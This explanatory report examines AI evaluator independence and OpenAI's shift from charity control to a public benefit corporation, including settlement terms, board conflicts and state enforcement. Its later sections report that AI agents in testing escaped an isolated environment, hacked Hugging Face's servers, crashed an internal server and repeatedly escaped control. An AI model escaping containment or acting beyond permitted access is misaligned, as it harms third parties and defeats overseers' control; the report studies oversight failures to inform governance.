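A parliamentary committee could not get the missing evidence either. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons' business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on November 27. A week later, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to supply the unredacted report or the missing information, but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). The committee could ask about the redactions because METR had the right to mention them, but that right gave the committee no way to compel disclosure.

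Under Transluce's terms at OpenAI, the complete findings also go to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the committee of the OpenAI charity's board that can require safety measures or halt a release. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the SSC. The public will not see the results for internal models, but the SSC will, which helps only if it is willing to use its power over the company.

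The program also falls short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access." Transluce says its six-week pilot does not provide this. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to set up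 the program, but thought OpenAI had not met Altman's pledge.

Apollo Research and OpenAI soon disagreed about the scope of their pilot. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described a four-month project in which six people would study whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and use inside OpenAI. In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training." OpenAI called this a mischaracterization, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might not be able to reach a definite conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

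### The dismissals at OpenAI

Some safety researchers take their expertise from an evaluator to a company. Mikita Balesni had worked at Apollo Research while it was still part of a charity, and Tomek Korbak had worked at the British government's AI Security Institute. In 2025 they led a paper that urged developers to preserve people's ability to monitor how AI models reason. Both later joined OpenAI, where Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to preserve that ability.

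In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that the company suspected them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. A week later the three denied wrongdoing in an open letter to the SSC and others.

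ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in after its AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face's servers. He said talking to METR was his job. The letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

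Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the messages or said which policies the three broke. A company may need to punish real leaks, and an evaluator that receives secrets without permission could risk losing its access. But the letter warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. If so, evaluators will learn less from employees even when contracts permit interviews.

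California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. The law doesn't list private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who takes the same concern to METR has weaker protection, even if METR is better able to understand it.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

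Disclosure of funding is the most common safeguard, and there is good reason to want it. In medicine, a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) found that drug and device studies with company sponsors reached favorable conclusions about a third more often than others. Disclosure alone does not remove this bias. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were high suggested about $20 on average when this incentive was secret, and about $24 when they had to disclose it. The guessers allowed for the conflict, but not by enough. Disclosure works better when somebody can act on it. For example, the FrontierMath mathematicians could have declined to contribute if they had known about OpenAI's involvement.

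Cooling-off periods, which separate a person's work for a company from their work judging it, have less direct support. The credit-rating study shows that the danger is real but did not test a cooling-off period. The rules for AI evaluators are also incomplete. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, has a standard called AEF-1. Its employment question covers only staff who work for the company at the time of the evaluation. Bak-Coleman points out that this omits recent jobs and pending offers. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks about the previous four years. Bak-Coleman also writes, citing METR's own disclosures, that one person on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks about a job there. METR could still correctly answer "no" to the employment question.

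Recusal is more practical than banning an evaluator's staff from later taking jobs at the companies they assess. Such a ban would be hard to enforce in California and would make evaluators less attractive to the few people with the right skills. An evaluator can instead require staff to report job talks with a company and remove them from its assessment when talks begin. It can also bar people who used to work at a company from assessing it for a year or two, while letting them assess others.

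Publication rights have the clearest record in AI itself, though a short one. Epoch had no right to reveal OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, so contributors worked without knowing about it. METR could reveal that Anthropic had removed evidence, and within weeks members of parliament were questioning the company. Apollo could complain about its access while there was still time to change it. These rights place little burden on evaluators and do not require a company to release its secrets. But they depend on evaluators being willing to annoy a company whose permission they need for the next assessment. That is easier for a group with several years of funding from donors who have no stake in the company.

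## How did OpenAI turn from a charity into a company controlled by one?

OpenAI's charity created the company in 2019 and has legally controlled it since, so it should not have to bargain for access as outside evaluators do with AI companies. In practice, its power has also depended on who employs the researchers, who supplies the computers and who sits on the charity's board.

### A charity whose directors chose themselves

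OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in December 2015. Its founding documents, attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry, made the directors the charity's only voting members, so donors and employees had no vote. The directors elected the board each year, could remove a director without giving a reason, and voted on changes to the certificate of incorporation.

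The directors could even rewrite the charity's purpose. In 2015 it was to fund the development and distribution of AI technology, which the charity would seek to open source "when applicable." By 2020 it was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The later wording is much more compatible with a company that sells its models and keeps them secret.

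Besides cash donations, OpenAI (2024) reported receiving more than $100 million in computing credits and discounts, nearly all from Microsoft and Google. By 2019 it expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI. The founders had already agreed that they needed a for-profit company but disagreed about who should control it. Elon Musk, who gave $38 million, wanted control and the others refused, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Musk left the board in February 2018.

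### Profits capped at a hundred times the investment

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, which the charity's board controlled. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. Their returns were capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the charity.

The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment.

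| Investor's share of profits before the cap | Investor keeps | Charity gets the excess |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

The first round raised a little over $100 million, so those investors could collect more than $10 billion before the charity received any of the excess. A limit this high would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, which its founders thought possible.

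Later investors negotiated their own caps. According to the online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits now." But The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the original cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would reach about 620 times after ten years.

Most of the charity's staff moved to the new company, which soon had around 100 employees. The charity kept some educational programs, some policy work and the right to govern the company. It also transferred assets to the company. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, states that the charity received a capped stake in return, on top of its right to the excess profits. The lawyers described this as fair market value, based on an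 independent valuation that the charity's board had requested, but gave no figure.

Outsiders therefore can't check whether the charity got a fair price. Musk challenged the transfer of staff and intellectual property in *Musk v. Altman*. But in May 2026 the jury decided the case on a preliminary legal issue and did not rule on his claim that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

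### Microsoft's power without a vote

Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and a total of $13 billion by 2023. It put the money into the company, not the charity, and had no seat on the charity's board. It did not invest in the first round, so the 100-times cap on returns did not apply to it.

In return, Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI, according to Fortune (2019). Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, said at the time that OpenAI could still refuse to license any technology if licensing it would harm its mission. Microsoft's rights did not cover AGI, which OpenAI reserved for the charity to govern.

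OpenAI's lawyers argue that Microsoft has never controlled OpenAI, and they are right that it has never had voting control. But Microsoft built the supercomputers OpenAI used to train its models, had a license to much of OpenAI's technology, and could afford to hire its entire staff.

### November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the charity's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They had the legal power to do this without the consent of Microsoft or any other investor.

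The directors could not make anyone stay, however. Brockman resigned the day they dismissed Altman. On November 20 Microsoft announced that it would hire both men, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, although he had voted to dismiss Altman. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at some $86 billion, and the sale would have fallen through if the company had collapsed. Late on November 21 the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

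If the staff had left, the charity would still have owned a company with the rights to its models, but few people to develop them. Microsoft, whose directors have no duty to pursue OpenAI's mission, could have continued the work with the same researchers. Toner reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with that mission. This is a defensible reading of a charity's duties, but a collapse would help humanity only if the dangerous work also stopped, and Microsoft's offer meant that it probably wouldn't.

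OpenAI's lawyers reject the suggestion that employees acted for money and write that there is "no reason to question the integrity or genuineness" of their support. Some of that support surely came from loyalty. The directors had also told staff very little about why they had acted, so even employees without much at stake had little reason to side with them.

The board's public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fuller accounts came later:

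- Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not disclosed owning OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given directors inaccurate information about safety processes.
- Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another.
- The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or finances. It found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

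In all these accounts, the directors no longer trusted Altman, but the accounts differ on whether safety was part of the reason. OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's findings, and the firm was working for a board formed in the deal that brought Altman back. Toner and Sutskever were defending their own votes. Trust and safety are also harder to separate than the summary implies, because part-time directors rely on the chief executive for information about safety and cannot oversee it if they cannot believe him.

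Within months, the new board added five independent directors, a whistleblower hotline, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a committee on mission and strategy. Microsoft received a nonvoting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024. After these changes, the staff still worked for the company and had a financial stake in it. The consumer group Public Citizen later told the attorneys general in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit business since at least November 2023.

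### The plan to end charity control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the company into a public benefit corporation that would run the business without the charity's control. The charity would receive shares and hire its own staff to work on health care, education and science. OpenAI said that investors wanted ordinary shares and that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission."

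The second reason described what the 2019 structure was meant to do. The investors had considerable leverage. Some had made their money conditional on a new structure and could withdraw commitments or demand repayment if OpenAI failed to deliver it. OpenAI's lawyers told California that many others had declined to invest.

Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AI policy, warned that having a rich charity alongside it could give the PBC too much freedom to become a normal company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). The open letter *Not for Private Gain* expanded on this objection in April 2025. Its signatories included ten former OpenAI employees, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

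The signatories argued that no price could replace control, and pointed out that the plan would also change who could enforce the mission. At the time, attorneys general could sue the charity's directors on the public's behalf. Under the new plan, only shareholders could sue the PBC's directors over how they balanced profit and mission, and shareholders usually want more profit. The signatories compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

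OpenAI's best answer was that it could not influence AGI if richer competitors built it first. The letter argued that this assumes humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead, and that the charity's control was the main reason to believe so. It also noted that OpenAI had not explained why simpler shares required the charity to give up control, since a company can remove its profit caps without changing who controls it.

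In February 2025 Musk tried to stop the plan by leading a $97.4 billion bid for the charity's assets, which OpenAI called a sham. He also asked a federal court to block the conversion. Fortune (2025) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win, but she offered an early trial.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California were harder for OpenAI to resist. Delaware's Kathy Jennings had begun a review in October 2024, before OpenAI published its plan. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all, and credited talks with civic leaders and the two offices (OpenAI, 2025). It still planned to remove the profit caps. Altman said the caps had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies.

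So OpenAI separated the profit caps from nonprofit control, as the letter had suggested it could. Not for Private Gain, the group behind the letter, objected in a follow-up that directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would not have to put the mission first, which the old company's operating agreement had required. The right to choose directors would give the nonprofit less control if the law required those directors to balance the mission against profit.

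### The settlement of October 2025

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum with OpenAI on October 27, 2025. Delaware issued a parallel Statement of No Objection the next day, and OpenAI completed its recapitalization. The table draws on Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which compares the new structure with the earlier one and the original plan.

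| Power | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the business | Charity | PBC | PBC |
| Choose the company's directors | Charity | Shareholders | Charity |
| Remove them | Charity | Shareholders | Charity, or two-thirds of shareholders within limits |
| Put mission ahead of profit | In all decisions | In none | In safety and security decisions |
| Govern AGI | Charity | PBC | PBC, subject to the charity's safety powers |

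**Class N shares (clauses 2 and 7).** These shares give the charity the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors, and the charity can also remove them. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the PBC needs the charity's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or its material assets, issue more Class N stock, or create most other kinds of voting stock. Delaware's terms also preserve the charity's right to appoint and remove directors.

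The PBC's charter also lets shareholders remove directors, but only by a two-thirds vote and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The charity owned 26% of the stock at the restructuring, so if it opposed a removal, its opponents would need about 90% of the remaining shares. Microsoft held 27%, so they would need its agreement. This protection will weaken if the company issues new shares that reduce the charity's percentage.

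Under clause 8, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Delaware obtained the same rule, which goes well beyond ordinary PBC law. But neither state's terms clearly define "safety and security." The rule covers a decision to halt a dangerous model but may not cover lobbying against a safety law.

Under clauses 9 to 11, the Safety and Security Committee stays with the charity. It can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board but may attend the board's meetings and receive its information. The other members may sit on both boards.

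A contract between the charity and the PBC gives the committee its "effective approval right," based partly on a board resolution of September 2024. OpenAI had to give the contract to the attorney general but not to the public, and it has not published the resolution. The charity's board can change the committee's authority if it tells the attorney general in advance. Staff support is equally important, because part-time directors cannot review a laboratory's work alone. Under clause 13, the PBC must give the charity reasonable access to its research, models and employees free of charge, and the charity's board makes the final decision in any dispute over access.

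**Directors (clauses 14, 15 and 21).** At the restructuring, every director of the charity except Kolter also joined the PBC's board. The charity's board can dismiss the PBC's directors, but the two boards had mostly the same members. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance." Within a year of the restructuring, a second director had to serve only on the charity's board. Delaware describes this requirement as two charity-only directors, including the chair.

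A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete, noted that watchdog groups had documented possible conflicts of interest for three directors whose businesses bought from OpenAI or could benefit from its success. Directors on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties. Outside lawyers and the PBC's own compliance officer help provide this training.

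**Reports and meetings (clauses 17 and 18).** The PBC must report publicly on its mission every year, while Delaware law alone requires only a report to shareholders every two years. Members of the charity's mission committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior PBC managers must be available to meet it every quarter. Before this, the office could investigate OpenAI but had no regular schedule for asking questions.

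**Notice (clauses 19 and 20).** The charity must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, a reduction in its Class N rights or a headquarters outside California. The 21 days do not start until the notice contains all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to review the notice at the charity's expense. Delaware also receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

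The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) presents these terms as ensuring that the charity's safety mission comes first. Not for Private Gain was less satisfied, but called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan. It thought the states might supervise OpenAI more closely than before, because they now had specific promises to enforce as well as general duties.

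### What the memorandum leaves out

No clause in the memorandum gives the attorney general power to reject a proposal. Clause 20 mentions expenses for "making the determination," but no clause explains what the office may determine. If Bonta's successor opposed a sale of the company, the office would have 21 days to persuade the charity or go to court. Staff, donors and users are not parties to the memorandum, so they have no rights of their own under it.

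Clause 2 has a larger gap. The charity keeps control only "so long as" it holds the Class N shares, and the charity's board decides whether to give them up. If it does, clause 7 also ends, and the charity loses its right to approve a new mission or a sale. The list of events that require notice does not name a surrender of the shares, although one would probably count as a change of control.

The directors would still owe a fiduciary duty to the mission, and an attorney general could sue them for giving away control without good reason. But a court would have to judge their reasons, perhaps while the company warned that it would run out of money without a deal. A condition requiring a court's approval before the charity could surrender the shares would have been much stronger.

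Politics may help explain why the states settled for less. Several of the memorandum's opening paragraphs praise OpenAI's jobs and tax payments, and clause 1 keeps its headquarters in California. OpenAI executives had suggested to the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave the state if it didn't get its way, according to Obsolete, though Altman said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not make such threats. The states also faced a legal risk, since losing in court could have left them with no conditions.

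### A 26% stake worth $130 billion

At the restructuring, the charity exchanged its old financial rights for about 26% of the PBC. This stake was worth roughly $130 billion at the company's valuation of about $500 billion. Reports in January 2025 had put the charity's likely stake at $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company. The increase came partly from OpenAI's rising value and partly from a larger share.

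The charity also received a warrant, a right to more shares at a set price. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the warrant pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That requires growth of almost 17% a year. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the charity would get.

Whether this was a good exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. The old arrangement gave the charity a small stake, reportedly about 2%, and everything above the caps. Suppose that investors and employees could have received at most $1 trillion between them before reaching their caps. OpenAI has not published the real total. Leaving aside the 2%, the warrant and any new shares, the charity's position would be:

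| Total paid out by the company | Charity's share under the caps | Charity's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | About $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The new stake is better for the charity if OpenAI is merely very successful, but much worse if it earns the kind of fortune the caps were designed to share. In that case, even a generous warrant might not make up the difference. Defenders can reasonably reply that $130 billion in shares is worth more than a claim on profits that may never exist. But the investors wanted the caps removed, which suggests they thought the largest payouts were at least possible.

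The price of control is harder to settle. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the charity was not selling control, so Musk's bid was irrelevant and no premium was due. They were only partly right, because the charity kept the power to appoint directors but lost its authority over most business decisions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Obsolete cites, thought that control alone should entitle the charity to 20% to 40% of the company, or $100 billion to $200 billion at the October valuation, before any payment for the caps. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the transaction but did not put a value on the lost control in its announcement.

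*Not for Private Gain* would rule out any such figure. Obsolete suggested that money might serve the mission better than control if it went to a wholly independent charity. With $150 billion, such a charity could campaign for binding safety rules on every AI company, while control of OpenAI affects only one.

The charity that emerged in October 2025 lacks this independence. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced that the charity would spend an initial $25 billion on health and on technical work to make society more resilient to AI. Its wealth consists mainly of OpenAI shares, and nearly all its directors also ran the PBC. If it campaigned for a rule that slowed OpenAI down, it would reduce the value of its own endowment. The warrant adds to the problem because the charity, whose committee can halt a release, gains most when OpenAI grows fastest.

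## Have the conditions set on OpenAI's restructuring been enforced?

California and Delaware attached about twenty conditions to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Over the next year OpenAI met those that are easy to check, such as keeping its headquarters in California and adding a director who serves only on the charity's board. Outsiders cannot check most of the others, because OpenAI has not published the contracts and committee decisions involved. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but under general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance rather than under the restructuring conditions.

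| Promise | What happened | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| A second director who serves only on the charity's board, within a year | Paul Christiano joined on September 9, 2026 | The charity's board |
| Power for the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to delay or halt a model | Two formal requests for delay, dates unknown | The SSC |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company in July 2026; what the directors considered is not public | Several states issued subpoenas; California sued |
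| Staff and resources for the charity | First full-time hires in March 2026, none known to work on oversight | Nobody in public |
| A public report on the mission at least once a year | None appears to have come out by early December 2026 | Critics listed what it should contain |
| A majority of independent directors at the company | Several directors have business ties to OpenAI | A House committee opened an inquiry; ten states wrote to the securities regulator |

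Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition behind the previous year's open letter, reviewed twenty conditions in September. It judged OpenAI compliant with five, a finding that is somewhat more credible because the coalition opposed the restructuring. It presumed compliance with eight more because no breach was publicly known, which is weak evidence when the documents are confidential. It listed three as potentially broken: the rule that safety decisions consider only the mission, the duty to provide the charity with staff and resources, and the requirement for independent directors. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

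### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit concerned OpenAI's conduct before the restructuring, not the new conditions. Musk sued in federal court in August 2024, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust by turning a charity he had funded into a business, and had unjustly enriched themselves. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers used an advisory jury, whose verdict did not bind her. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. Musk said he would appeal.

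The court therefore never decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI broke it, or whether the charity got a fair price when it moved its staff and technology into the company. Time limits are a particular problem for donors because a charity may change over several years, and a donor who waits to see where it is heading can miss the deadline. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring a case over charitable assets, so the state could still raise some of the questions that Musk raised too late.

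The trial also made OpenAI's directors testify under oath and produce documents about their investments. Much of what the public knows about the charity's oversight since the restructuring comes from that evidence.

### Two directors out of eleven

At the restructuring, the charity had eight directors, and all but Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, also sat on the company's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the US bank BNY, to both boards. Christiano joined only the charity's board in September, bringing it to eleven directors. Nine of them sat on both boards, up from seven, and two served only the charity, up from one.

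Christiano is an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI and has since advised the US government. The OpenAI Foundation, as the charity is now called, announced that he would join the SSC and attend the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of permanently losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and called these figures subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. He also wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices by joining.

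The *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page by campaigners who had lobbied California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, marks a year since the agreement. It credits OpenAI with meeting the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, "but not the intent," and describes the appointment, about six weeks before the deadline, as closer to public relations than to good governance. The timing does suggest outside pressure, since the hacking scandal had broken in July. But if OpenAI had wanted only good publicity, it could have made a safer choice than a director who publicly doubts that the company is on track.

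The wording of California's condition leaves some doubt about whether OpenAI met it. Clause 14 of the California Attorney General's memorandum requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the SSC's chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" refers to the people who were directors in October 2025, one of them had to leave the company's board, and none did. If it means anyone who is a director when the year ends, Christiano's appointment is enough. The Delaware Department of Justice asked only for two directors who do not serve on the company's board. Even the critics treat the condition as met, so a legal dispute over the word is unlikely. But OpenAI's approach left more people on both boards than the stricter reading would have.

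The overlap matters most if the charity ever has to use its strongest power, dismissing the company's directors. Nine of the eleven people voting would be deciding whether to remove members of a board they sit on.

### Directors with stakes in OpenAI's partners

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to the campaigners' report card, which draws on evidence from the Musk case. About $1.7 billion of this is in Helion, a fusion energy company that OpenAI was discussing buying power from. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and board member Adam D'Angelo all held shares.

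Other directors run businesses that buy from OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, is chief executive of Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer, and both bankers who joined in July lead companies that are also customers. Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten directors in office before Christiano joined had commercial ties, including investments in the wider AI market.

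The report card overstates its evidence when it calls the pattern self-dealing. A director's stake shows that the director could gain from a contract, not that the director influenced it or that OpenAI paid too much. Directors can also recuse themselves, and OpenAI would need chips and electricity whether or not its directors had stakes in the suppliers.

OpenAI's published account of its structure describes every director it lists except Altman as independent, including Taylor and D'Angelo. The memorandum allows this because the company's board decides who qualifies. OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders cannot tell what standard the board applied or who left the room during the Cerebras decision. The House Oversight Committee has begun investigating Altman's dealings, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission,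 which regulates share listings, to examine them.

### Did OpenAI drop "safely" from its mission?

US charities describe their mission on their yearly tax return. OpenAI's returns used to describe its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity," unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. A later return omitted both "safely" and the phrase about financial return. Ebrahim (2026), a scholar at Tufts University, pointed out the change, and Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had "removed all safety language from its mission statement" when it restructured.

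The mission line on a tax return is only a description, and the charity's legal purpose is set out in its certificate of incorporation. Since 2020, the certificate has stated that purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, without the word "safely." For several years, the mission on OpenAI's tax returns differed slightly from the one in its certificate. Clause 3 of the memorandum preserves the certificate's version and gives the company the same mission. The new tax return matched the description to the legal text and removed no duty that a court could have enforced.

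The critics have a better argument about the certificate itself. On safety questions, it requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, which never mentions safety. A director who sincerely believes that humanity benefits most if OpenAI builds powerful AI quickly could approve a risky test without thinking about shareholders.

### The Hugging Face attack and the safety committee

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident concerned safety, the area where the charity had kept the most power. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees safety in the development of OpenAI's models as well as their release.

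Kolter testified in May that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said nobody had resisted. His testimony is the best public evidence that any part of the charity has restrained the company. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models were involved or why the committee acted, and the delays may have come before the restructuring.

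The committee reviews a model before its release, which gives the committee an obvious chance to object. But during testing, employees make many smaller decisions that part-time directors may never hear about. According to Not For Private Gain, on June 27 OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required." Agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company resumed its cyber tests three days later. OpenAI learned that its own models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face had reported it.

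By September OpenAI had not disclosed whether anyone told the SSC about these warning signs. The committee could not have used its power if nobody told it. If it was told, it either judged the risk acceptable or failed to act. The mission-only rule has the same limitation, because it applies to directors and the crucial decisions may never have reached them.

Afterwards, OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation of the attack. The company also paused some training and testing while it strengthened security, then restarted its largest training run on August 28. It is not publicly known whether the committee approved the restart. The SSC is getting more information than it used to. It was one of the addressees of the letter from the three dismissed researchers, and it will receive the full findings of Transluce, the outside assessor. But there is no public evidence that it has its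 own staff to study this material.

The OpenAI Foundation's announced hires include a chief financial officer, a director of operations and the heads of its grant programs. At the trial, a lawyer asked its chair, Taylor, whether the charity had staff working on AI safety research. Taylor said it was "not a research organization" but a "grantmaking organization," and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety." His answer suggests that he thinks of the charity's work mainly as giving away money, but it does not prove that the charity neglects oversight, because the question was about research. The memorandum entitles the charity to free help from the company's staff, so its board can fix any staff shortage.

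OpenAI's written safety rules are also out of date. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is too dangerous to release, dates from April 2025 and does not mention the SSC's power to halt a release. OpenAI promised in August to revise it. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and EU rules. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Not For Private Gain points out that the second document is weaker and mostly covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders. The Hugging Face attack came from models in internal testing. OpenAI's promises about such models in the Preparedness Framework are stronger, but it faces less legal risk if it breaks them.

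The company's yearly report on its mission would be a natural place to explain the committee's role. The first report was due around late October 2026, a year after OpenAI completed the restructuring. The memorandum requires reports "at least annually" but sets no date, so OpenAI could argue that it still has time.

### Subpoenas, then a lawsuit

States that had no part in the restructuring agreements were among the first to act. In June 2026, a few weeks before the Hugging Face attack, 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). In August, the Alabama Attorney General subpoenaed the company about the attack, after joining other states in a letter demanding answers. By mid-November, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm that they say its chatbot caused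 to children and vulnerable adults.

Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reports that California also issued a subpoena. Delaware's subpoena became public on November 2 in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

On November 16, California Attorney General Bonta sued the charity and the company in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws. One bans unfair competition, which in California includes unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning a condition that harms or endangers the community. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew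 to be flawed, and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

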